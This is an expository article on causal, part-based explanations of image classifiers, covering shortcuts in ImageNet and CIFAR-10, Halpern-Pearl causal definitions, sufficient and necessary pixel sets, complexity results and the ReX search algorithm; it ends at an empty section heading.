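# Causal explanations of image classifiers by object parts, and the problem of shortcuts in ImageNet and CIFAR-10

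## Image classifiers, object parts and shortcuts

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a digital picture a class label, such as "hummingbird", and a confidence. Classifiers reach high accuracy on standard collections of photographs, but accuracy does not show what in a picture led to the label. Researchers in causal explanation investigate this by changing the picture and checking whether the label changes. Many of them prefer explanations based on object parts, because a person can read a list of parts and dispute it. Object parts are the regions of a picture that people name as components of the object, such as a beak or a wheel.

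A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder could be relying on the long bill, the wings, the feeder or some mixture of these, and the label alone doesn't show which. The feeder is a serious candidate, since *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet, a large training collection, and part of a feeder in another 15%.

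An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The grid doesn't mark where a bird ends and the feeder it sits on begins. The classifier, typically a neural network, computes a score for each class from the grid, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the network's weights until its labels match the ones people gave the training pictures. The network can learn any pattern in those pictures that helps it match the labels, even if the pattern has nothing to do with birds.

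### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Much of the evidence about what classifiers rely on comes from two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet-1k is a fixed subset of ImageNet that its builders chose for an annual competition. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The builders typed class names into Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. The labels are accurate (a check of 1,500 test pictures found five errors) and often very specific, with 120 classes for dog breeds.

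Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, however many things it shows, and the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average. The rest of the picture can contain other things, such as bird feeders, that a classifier might use as shortcuts. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that its purpose was to test whether algorithms learn what the object looks like or what its surroundings look like.

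CIFAR-10 has far fewer pictures and classes than ImageNet, and the pictures are much smaller. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, smaller than some computer icons.

The CIFAR-10 pictures come from a larger collection, described in *80 million tiny images*, that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built after testing how far they could shrink a photograph before people failed to recognise it. At CIFAR-10's size, 32 by 32 pixels in colour, participants sorted scenes into 15 kinds with more than 80% accuracy, only 7% below their score at full resolution. They could also outline objects and name most of them correctly. But some of the smallest objects were unrecognisable when the researchers cut them out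 and showed them alone, so people had been naming them almost entirely from context.

The small size of CIFAR-10 images matters for explanations by parts. A beak may cover a handful of pixels, and a viewer calls it a beak because of its position on the bird. Even whole animals can be hard to tell apart at this size. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) gives deer and horse as a pair that people may confuse.

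ImageNet photographs are detailed enough to show object parts, but people still have to decide what the parts are. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) outlined named parts in 100 training pictures from each of the 1,000 classes, producing 406,364 outlines. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work. The part names came from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, when it listed them. A hammer, for instance, has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. For other classes, volunteers chose the parts they thought important for recognising the object. They chose head, body, foot and tail for most four-legged animals and added horns for the ram. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal counts as one part. The strings of an acoustic guitar lie over the fingerboard, and the annotators outlined only the fingerboard.

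These choices are sensible, but they affect any explanation by parts. If a classifier relied on guitar strings, an explanation built on these outlines would attribute the decision to the fingerboard. A feeder cannot appear among the parts of a hummingbird, because Li and colleagues required the parts to add up to the object. Researchers therefore also use the wider term "concept", which covers any nameable content of an image, including parts, whole objects, materials and backgrounds.

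Software can supply names more cheaply but less reliably. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) gave models that handle both pictures and text a marked region and a list of possible names. In a preliminary test on 500 photographs, one model named parts correctly 44% of the time from tight crops and 51% when the researchers enlarged the crops to 512 by 512 pixels. They argue that small crops blur the contours and textures that identify a small part. The models named whole objects correctly 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

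### What a saliency map leaves out

The most familiar way to explain a classifier's decision is a saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel by its estimated importance to the decision. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the simplest method, which calculates, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The widely used Grad-CAM method works on a late layer of the network, where the grid is coarser but carries more information about the class, and produces a smooth heatmap. *CE-FAM* (2025) includes RISE in its survey of the field. RISE and similar methods cover the image with many different masks, then combine the masks according to the score the classifier gives each masked image. RISE is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas Grad-CAM needs access to the network's interior.

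Suppose the heatmap for the hummingbird photograph is brightest around the head. The map gives only a location, so the classifier may have responded to the head itself, the colour of the throat, the texture of the feathers or the thin dark line of the bill. If the bird is drinking, its bill is inside the feeder, and a coarse heatmap will cover both. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes a similar problem for bird species in general, as heatmaps tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so maps for different birds look almost identical.

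*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a more damaging example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", computed on the same photograph of a dog, look essentially the same. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, searches for the smallest set of pixels that suffices for a chosen class, and finds visibly different regions for two classes in a photograph of an ice-cream sundae. This is only one example, and the method does not name the regions it finds.

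Viewers have to name what a saliency map highlights themselves, and they can do it badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), researchers trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, in a way that let them know roughly whether each network relied more on the image or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked which mattered more to the network. People were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those maps date from 2017, but it is hard to show that newer ones are better, because the usual quality measures are too fragile to support a ranking of methods, according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026).

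Naming the parts of a saliency map is only a partial remedy, because the underlying scores stay the same. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages saliency over named segments across 100 pictures of a class, such as Chihuahua or zebra, so that a person does not have to inspect every map.

A saliency map also cannot highlight something that is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to tell sheep from cows, with a coloured patch planted as a false cue. The classifier then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these mistakes, could not reveal the cause, which was the absence of the patch.

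### Correlation and intervention

The dataset alone can't show which parts a classifier uses. Even if bills appear in nearly every hummingbird picture and hardly anywhere else, the classifier may not use the bill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller, so shape, size and position all predicted the label. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use position and not shape.

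Moving the stars is an intervention, a deliberate change to one input while the others stay fixed, made to see whether the output changes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) gives the example of a hiring study. University staff received résumés that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. They were more likely to favour John, and because nothing else differed, the name must have caused the preference.

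Photographs are harder to edit than résumés, because removing a feeder means putting something in its place. Masking replaces the feeder's pixels with a fixed value, such as black or the dataset mean. Inpainting fills the region with plausible content from a generative model, for example more of the foliage behind the feeder.

A set of pixels or parts is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when everything else is masked. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also sufficient. A set is necessary if masking it alone changes the label. A bird's bill might be sufficient but not necessary, if the wings alone would also produce the label. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary. Responsibility is a number from 0 to 1 that ranks a pixel or region by its share in causing the label.

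### Two causal questions

All of these terms concern what in the image caused the classifier's output. Writers often confuse this with another causal question, which is what in the world makes the object belong to its class. A hummingbird is a hummingbird because of its ancestry and anatomy, and editing a photograph has no bearing on either. The feeder can cause the classifier to output "hummingbird", but the bird would still be a hummingbird at a flower.

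The word "causal" can describe relationships in the world or within the classifier. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* defines spurious correlations as associations that do not reflect meaningful or causal relationships. This is right about sheep and coloured patches in the world, but the patch did cause the classifier's outputs, which is why the experiment worked.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but does not belong to the labelled object, and it can fail elsewhere. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish the presence of such a cue in the data from a classifier's reliance on it. A feeder, for example, is a correlated feature if it often appears with hummingbirds but can also appear without them. It becomes spurious if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, and harmful if the feeder alone, with no bird in the picture, is enough to produce the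 label. Neuhaus and colleagues do not consider every spurious feature a fault, since people also use context to become more certain of what they are looking at.

### The origin of "shortcut learning"

The term "shortcut learning" in its current sense goes back to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which researchers still cite for it, as in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026). The 2020 paper brought together problems that different fields had already studied as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and argued that they had a common structure.

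Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that give the right labels on the training pictures and on new pictures from the same source, but fail when the pictures change in a systematic way. The intended solution is a rule that also works under those changes. In their best-known example, a network recognises cows in pastures but fails on cows at the beach because it learned to rely on grass.

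Good test results therefore offer little protection against shortcuts. The test pictures in CIFAR-10 are a random selection from the same pool as the training pictures, and the builders of ImageNet gathered their test photographs by the same method as the rest. Photographers' habit of picturing hummingbirds next to feeders affects both the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on feeders gets credit for it. The data also do not show which rule the designers intended. In the stars-and-moons example, shape is the intended solution only because people expect it to be.

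The 2020 definition of a shortcut is somewhat broader than a cue outside the object, because Geirhos and colleagues also include heavy reliance on texture. In their example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant, but classifying by skin texture alone fails because it ignores everything else about the animal. Texture is therefore a borderline case if a shortcut has to lie outside the labelled object.

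People can name cues such as grass, feeders and elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues also mention subtler ones, including fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 could label pictures confidently and correctly from 5% of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. People could not recognise any part of an object in those pixels.

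## What it means for part of an image to cause a classification

The simplest causal test is to mask one part of a picture and check whether the label changes. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test: but for this part, the classifier would have given a different label. The test works when the label depends on a single part, but it can fail to identify any cause when any of several parts would have been enough on its own.

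Suppose a photograph of a duck on a pond has four regions: head (H), body (B), water (W) and sky (S). A classifier outputs "duck" if the head is visible, or if the body and the water are both visible. Masking the head leaves the body and water, which still produce the label. Masking any other single region leaves the head, which is enough by itself. Removing one region at a time therefore finds no cause. Yet something in the picture must have caused the label, because the classifier does not output "duck" when the whole picture is masked.

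The label is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause at the same time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that but-for tests systematically miss such causes, and that this also misleads researchers who study the components inside neural networks. A usable definition of cause has to cover sets of regions as well as single regions.

### A causal model of one picture

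Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, build a causal model M for each image x and classifier N. The model has one binary variable per pixel, v₁ to vₙ, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. An outcome variable, O, is 1 if N gives the partly masked image the same label as the original and 0 if it gives any other label.

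Each pixel variable can affect O but not any other pixel variable. A context, written u, fixes which pixels are visible before anyone intervenes. The two main contexts are u₁, in which every pixel is visible, and u₀, in which every pixel is masked. To find the effect of an intervention, researchers mask or restore the chosen pixels, run the classifier and read off the label, so the method is black-box.

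The variables can also stand for regions. The duck example has four variables, and O = H ∨ (B ∧ W), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "actual causes", the causes of a particular event that happened, as opposed to general tendencies. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a later version of it to pictures. Let X be a set of variables with actual values x, and let φ be the event to explain, such as O = 1. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if it meets three conditions:

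- **AC1.** The cause and the effect both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** Changing X would have prevented φ, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. That is, there are a setting x′ and a set Z of other variables, with actual values z, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, Z ← z] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left. Square brackets contain interventions, and ¬ means "not".

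If Z is empty, AC2 is the but-for test applied to a set. Chockler and Halpern use a well-known story to explain why Z is needed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause under AC2.

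*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because she would then fail the credit check. Changing only her credit would not either, because the bank would still reject her without checking it. But she did not in fact fail a credit check, and a male applicant who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender is the cause of the rejection.

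Holding other variables fixed adds nothing in the picture model, because masking one pixel doesn't change the others. The definition handles the duck example because it allows several regions to change together. Masking {H} leaves the body and water, and the label stays, so {H} fails AC2. Masking {H, B} removes the label, but masking either region alone does not, so {H, B} is an actual cause, as is {H, W}. By Halpern's convention, each part of a cause is also a cause, so the head, body and water are all causes of "duck", but the sky is not.

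### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Chockler and colleagues define an explanation by starting from the fully masked picture and restoring pixels. A set of pixels X is sufficient if restoring it brings back the label, (M, u₀) ⊨ [X ← 1] (O = 1), and is an explanation only if it is also minimal. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add the opposite test, starting from the full picture. X is necessary if masking it removes the label, (M, u₁) ⊨ [X ← 0] (O = 0). A complete set passes both tests, and it is minimal if no proper subset passes both.

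| Set | Output with only this set visible | Output with only this set masked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | duck | duck | minimal sufficient |
| {B, W} | duck | duck | minimal sufficient |
| {H, B} | duck | not duck | minimal necessary, minimal complete |
| {H, W} | duck | not duck | minimal necessary, minimal complete |
| {H, B, W} | duck | not duck | sufficient and necessary, but not minimal |
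| {S} | not duck | duck | neither |

The minimal necessary sets are exactly the actual causes of "duck" in the full picture. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set is minimal sufficient exactly when masking it is an actual cause of the label's absence in the fully masked picture. The proof assumes that the fully masked picture gets a different label from the original. Otherwise, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation is blank.

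Chockler and colleagues rank regions by responsibility, which is one over the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the pixel or region, and 0 if no such set does. The head scores 1, the body and water 1/2 each, and the sky 0. An older measure, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, ranks the regions differently on the full picture. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. The label doesn't depend on the head until the body is masked, or on the body or water until the head is masked, so k is 1 and all three score 1/2. The newer score has the advantage of showing that the head alone can produce the label.

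These definitions don't take confidence into account, which can lead to weak explanations. ImageNet has so many classes that a label can rank first with very little confidence. Kelly and Chockler show an image that a network labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, where the minimal sufficient set keeps the label with confidence of only 0.04. They therefore add a threshold δ. If the original confidence is c, a sufficient set is δ-confident when the classifier's confidence on that set alone is at least δ × c. For a necessary set, the threshold applies to the classifier's confidence in the new label after masking. A δ-complete set meets both requirements.

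A 1-complete set is complete and reproduces the original confidence exactly. Matching that confidence can require extra pixels, which Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels. These can raise or lower the confidence. For example, the δ-complete set for the washbasin had a confidence of about 0.76, and the adjustment pixels brought it back down to 0.6.

### Overdetermined labels and the shortcut in {B, W}

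Water is not part of a duck, so the set {B, W} contains a shortcut. The classifier would fail on a duck asleep on grass with its head tucked away. Water alone is not enough to make the classifier output "duck", so it is not "harmful" in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues, but the classifier still relies on it.

An explanation that gave only {H} would be correct, minimal and reassuring, but it would not mention the water. This is a practical problem because most tools return a single explanation per picture. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) reports a real example, a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50, a widely used network, labels "racket". Two of the sufficient sets found in the photograph include part of the racket. Another is a patch of the player's shorts, which produces "racket" with slightly higher confidence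 (0.25) than either of those two (about 0.23).

Overdetermination is common in ImageNet. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening searched 3,923 pictures for sufficient sets that share no pixels. They found only one set in 333 pictures and at least two in the other 92%. When they required each set to keep 90% of the original confidence, the number of pictures with a single set rose to 2,052, a little over half. Many of the extra sets are evidently weak, but a tool that returns one explanation still misses at least one set that meets the 90% requirement in nearly half the pictures.

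An image can in principle have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. None of them can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem n pixels have at most "n choose n/2" such sets. This limit is six for four regions and more than 10³⁰⁶ for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture. It is reached, for example, by a classifier that only checks whether at least half the pixels are green, because every set of half the pixels in an all-green picture is then a minimal sufficient set.

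### Sufficiency in more than one context

Restoring pixels to a blank picture tests sufficiency in one context only. Chockler and Halpern start from a stricter notion. For X = x to be a sufficient cause of φ, four conditions must hold:

- **SC1.** X = x and φ both hold in the actual context.
- **SC2.** Some member of X is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **SC3.** Setting X to x produces φ in every context.
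- **SC4.** No smaller part of X meets the other conditions.

SC2 is awkward to check, because it requires a search for actual causes. Their Theorem 1 makes the search unnecessary under five assumptions about a wider set of variables X′, which for a classifier is the set of all pixels:

- (a) The variables in X′ do not affect one another.
- (b) Every combination of their values occurs in some context.
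- (c) X′ includes everything that directly affects φ.
- (d) Some combination of values makes φ false.
- (e) X lies within X′.

Under these assumptions, SC1, SC3 and SC4 imply SC2. A smallest set of changes that removes the label is an actual cause, and it must change some member of X, since otherwise X would keep its values and SC3 would guarantee the label. In the duck picture, the actual causes {H, B} and {H, W} each overlap both {H} and {B, W}.

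Assumption (a) is essential. Suppose a switch A copies a switch B, and a lamp lights if either is on. Turning A on always lights the lamp, so A passes the sufficiency tests. But B is an actual cause by itself, because turning B off also turns A off and so puts out the lamp. A is not part of any actual cause, since adding it to B would break minimality.

Chockler and Halpern also correct an earlier account by Mothilal and colleagues, which required an explanation to contain a whole actual cause in each context. Under that requirement, neither {H} nor {B, W} would explain "duck" in the full picture, although each is clearly sufficient.

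### Adding pixels can change the label

A classifier is monotonic if restoring more of the original picture never removes the label. For such a classifier, a set that is sufficient against a blank background is sufficient in every partial masking. The duck rule is monotonic, but real image classifiers are not. Kelly and Chockler took a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" and found a small set of pixels sufficient for that label. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (they give the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

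Suppose the classifier outputs "goose" when only the head and the sky are visible, and otherwise follows the duck rule. {H} is still sufficient against a blank background, but no longer in every context. The minimal sets that are sufficient in every context are now {H, B}, {H, W} and {B, W}. Each contains a set that is minimal sufficient against a blank background. This holds in general, because a set that is sufficient in every context is also sufficient against a blank background. Kelly and Chockler's Lemma 4.2 has this inclusion backwards.

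Masking the body and water now leaves the head and sky, and the label becomes "goose". So {B, W} is a necessary set, although it shares no region with the sufficient set {H}. This cannot happen with a monotonic classifier, because every sufficient set overlaps every necessary one. For real classifiers, Kelly and Chockler prove this overlap only for sets that are sufficient in all the relevant contexts.

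Sets of that kind also connect causal explanations with an older, logic-based tradition, which treats the classifier as an explicit formula. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is the same as a minimal set that is sufficient in all possible contexts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the label if they changed and the rest stayed fixed. For the original picture, contrastive explanations are the minimal necessary sets, which for the first duck rule are {H, B} and {H, W}. Kelly and Chockler instead equate them with the minimal sufficient sets, here {H} and {B, W}, which is right only if the starting point is the fully masked picture.

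Guarantees over all contexts are hard to obtain and not always useful. Logic-based methods are usually computable only for monotonic or linear models. Chockler and colleagues add that requiring sufficiency regardless of the other pixels gives much less intuitive results for images, and they keep the single blank context.

### Explaining "no tumour"

Some labels mean that something is absent, such as "no tumour" for a brain scan. Restoring pixels to a blank scan is a poor test of which pixels cause that label, because the classifier may well label the blank scan "no tumour" before any pixels are restored.

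Chockler and Halpern argue that the general definition is adequate if it allows for probability. They grade an explanation by two numbers, α and β. α is a lower bound on the probability, among contexts that have both X = x and the label, that some member of X is part of an actual cause. β is a lower bound on the probability that setting X to x produces the label. If the explanation of "cat" is a cat's head, β cannot exceed the share of pictures that would be labeled "cat" if someone pasted the head into them.

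This scheme works poorly for rare events. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so among scans of typical people, "no tumour" is very likely given almost any pixel. A single pixel could then score highly on both α and β without explaining anything. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. They compare this to a radiologist who points to the most suspicious regions and says why each is harmless. If the smallest possible tumour has a known size, a net of dark patches spaced more closely than that size would also be an explanation.

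This definition does not come with an algorithm. Existing black-box tools rank pixels by importance, but "no tumour" has no obvious ranking because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead find a similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, extract the pixels that were sufficient for that label, and shift a patch of the healthy-labelled scan towards those values until its label changes. The result shows how the scan would have had to differ for the classifier to label it as having a tumour, which is arguably what a doctor wants to know.

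### Whether pixels are causally independent

Theorem 1 and the simple form of AC2 depend on the assumption that pixels don't affect one another. Researchers who use this assumption have disagreed about it in print. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern call it "not true in practice", because if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They still adopt it because it makes explanations much easier to extract, and they call for research on the causal structure among pixels. In their example, turning on the first of two pixels forces the second off, and the label is "active" if either is on. The but-for test fails here in the same way as in the Suzy and Billy example.

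The 2026 paper by Chockler and colleagues argues that assuming independence is accurate for images as well as convenient, because a classifier works on data rather than the scene behind it. Ears and eyes occur together because of cats' anatomy, but covering the ear in a photograph does not change the pixels of the eye. Similarly, a person standing in front of a bus hides part of it but leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

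The 2026 argument is the better one for this purpose. Chockler and Halpern's cat example concerns how the photograph came about, while the variables in the model describe which pixels someone has masked, and anyone can mask one pixel without touching another. However, Chockler and colleagues accept that independence may fail for models that are presented as learning causes, such as those that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a label. Independence also doesn't make a masked picture a normal one. Masking breaks the correlations that the classifier learned from, and the classifier's output may partly reflect that, so the choice of masking value matters.

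### When the variables are named parts

The same definitions apply to regions as to pixels. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), for example, uses superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It looks for minimal sets of them that keep at least 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. However, the range of possible explanations changes, because an explanation can only include regions that someone has marked out.

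Suppose an annotator outlines the duck as a single region, D, instead of separating head and body. D is then sufficient and necessary by itself. The set {B, W} can no longer be stated, and the responsibility of the water falls from 1/2 to 0. The explanation no longer shows the classifier's shortcut, even though the classifier has not changed.

Leaving out the background instead hides its role in the classification. The ImageNet part outlines by Li and colleagues, for example, would include the head and body but not the water, so anyone using them has to decide whether to mask the water. If the water always stays visible, {B} becomes sufficient, and the result is credited to the body alone even though it also needs the water. If the water is always masked, only {H} is sufficient, and the explanation misses that the body and water together also produce the label.

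Coarse divisions also seem to affect how many sufficient sets a search finds in practice. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that a search over a 7 by 7 grid found more than one sufficient set in about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. In their own comparison, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening also got 30% from a grid method of this kind, but 48% from their more flexible search on the same pictures, both with a 90% confidence threshold. The methods differ in other ways too, so the grid may not explain the whole gap.

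A sufficient set of parts always contains a sufficient set of pixels, which may be far smaller than the parts themselves. If the head is enough for "duck", the cause could be the shape of the bill or a few dark pixels around the eye. "The head" is a true answer in both cases, but a reader will probably imagine the bill. The minimal set of pixels can also cut across parts, such as the edge of the wing and a strip of water, so that no list of whole parts describes it exactly. In an extreme case, CIFAR-10 networks label pictures from a scattered 5% of the pixels.

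### The difficulty of exact answers

A picture divided into four regions can be masked in only 16 ways, few enough to check them all, but a picture with n pixels can be masked in 2ⁿ ways. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete. Someone who already knows a smaller set that works can easily refute a wrong candidate, but no known method quickly confirms every correct one.

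For the proof, Chockler and colleagues take a logical formula with n yes/no variables and construct a classifier for images of n pixels. The classifier keeps its label in two situations: when the visible pixels satisfy the formula and some pixel is masked, or when all pixels are visible and do not satisfy it. The full set of pixels is then a minimal sufficient set exactly if the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

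The check is hard because real classifiers are not monotonic. With a monotonic classifier, it would be enough to test each set formed by removing one pixel from the candidate, because if none of those sets works, no smaller set does. With a real classifier, a much smaller set may work even though every intermediate set fails.

Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary sets, complete sets and sets that are sufficient in many contexts. The exact difficulty they give for the last case is doubtful, because it assumes that one can quickly check a smaller set against all contexts, and there may be exponentially many. The problem is still at least as hard as the single-context one. Chockler and colleagues show that computing responsibility exactly is also intractable.

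How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set, rather than just one with no redundant pixels, depends on what happens to the other pixels. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for a common type of neural network, the problem is NP-complete if the other pixels take a fixed masking value. If the set must work for a range of values of those pixels, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) had already placed the smallest-set problem for multilayer networks in that class, but found it easy for a single-layer perceptron.

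Requiring a set to succeed only with high probability does not make a minimal set easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such a minimal set is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are far simpler than image classifiers, while the version without probabilities can be solved in polynomial time. The reason is again a lack of monotonicity, since fixing one more feature can lower the probability of the label.

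Practical tools therefore use approximations. ReX, the program that Chockler and colleagues built on these definitions, estimates each pixel's responsibility and then restores pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. This guarantees a sufficient set of pixels but not a minimal one. Urbaniak and colleagues average over randomly sampled sets of variables instead of searching for one set that reveals a dependency. Their method yields a graded score and scales to much larger models, but it can miss a dependency that appears in only a few sets.

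## Finding a smallest set of pixels that is enough

Many ImageNet classifiers shrink a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 pixels and far too many subsets to test. ReX avoids testing most of them by starting with four large rectangles. It finds the rectangles that matter, splits them into smaller ones and repeats the process until the pieces are tiny. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) presents the first version, designed for photographs where a passer-by or dirt on the lens hides part of the object, so the decisive pixels may lie in separate places.

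### From four rectangles to a ranking of pixels

ReX cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them, masking the rest. There are 15 combinations, including the full picture. ReX uses the combinations that keep the label to determine each rectangle's responsibility.

Suppose the four rectangles happen to contain the head, body, water and sky of the duck photograph. Ten of the 15 combinations produce "duck", and the head again gets the highest responsibility. ReX then splits the rectangles in a combination that kept the label and repeats the test on the smaller pieces. By default it does this only for the combination with the smallest area, which here is probably the head alone. From this starting cut, ReX would not test the body and water further. A different cut, such as one through the head, might lead to them.

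If the smallest combination were the body and water together, masking one while splitting the other would change the label. ReX therefore keeps the water visible while it splits the body, then keeps the body visible while it splits the water. The rectangle that stays whole gains no extra responsibility while ReX splits the other.

ReX stops splitting when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four rectangles have the same responsibility. Responsibility can be equal when the decisive region lies in the middle of the picture and each rectangle contains a piece of it. ReX then tries another cut.

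At the end of each search, ReX divides a rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels. It repeats the search from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results, because any single cut can distort the ranking. Finally, it restores pixels to a fully masked picture in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

Chockler and colleagues show the effect of averaging on a photograph that ResNet50 labels "bus", in which a person hides the middle of the bus. The map of responsibility is crude after one starting cut. After ten it has two peaks, one on each side of the person, and after 100 the peak at the rear tyre dominates. They extracted two sufficient sets from the map after 30 cuts. One was the rear tyre alone. The other was the front tyre, which was not enough by itself, plus a small rectangle of the rear tyre.

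The pseudocode in the 2026 journal version does not match this account of responsibility. It counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones, which fits the older 1/(k + 1) measure. The definition probably changed between versions, since Chockler and colleagues used the older measure in an earlier version of the paper. The worked examples in the journal version follow the new definition.

### The cost of the search

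Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to 2ˢ·n·N, where s is the number of rectangles in each split, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting cuts. Each split takes up to 2ˢ runs, or 16 for four rectangles. A search down to single pixels would need at most about n splits, and ReX repeats the search N times.

For a picture of 50,176 pixels and 20 starting cuts, the bound is about 16 million runs. ReX needs far fewer in practice, because it discards most rectangles early and stops before it reaches single pixels. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the bound, whereas an exhaustive search needs twice as many runs for every pixel added. The bound assumes that the search does not keep returning to the same regions. Several overlapping combinations can keep the label, and splitting all of them would take more runs.

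The search is fast because it relies on the heuristic that the most important pixels lie in the rectangles with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail, especially for adversarial images (those altered to fool a classifier), but say they do not encounter failures in practice.

Scattered evidence is harder for ReX to handle. If a label needs a few pixels from each corner of the picture, only the full picture keeps the label, so all four rectangles score 1/4 and the search stops with nothing to rank. ReX could therefore miss sparse sets like those that Carter and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, a dataset that Chockler and colleagues did not include in their tests.

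### Comparison with other tools

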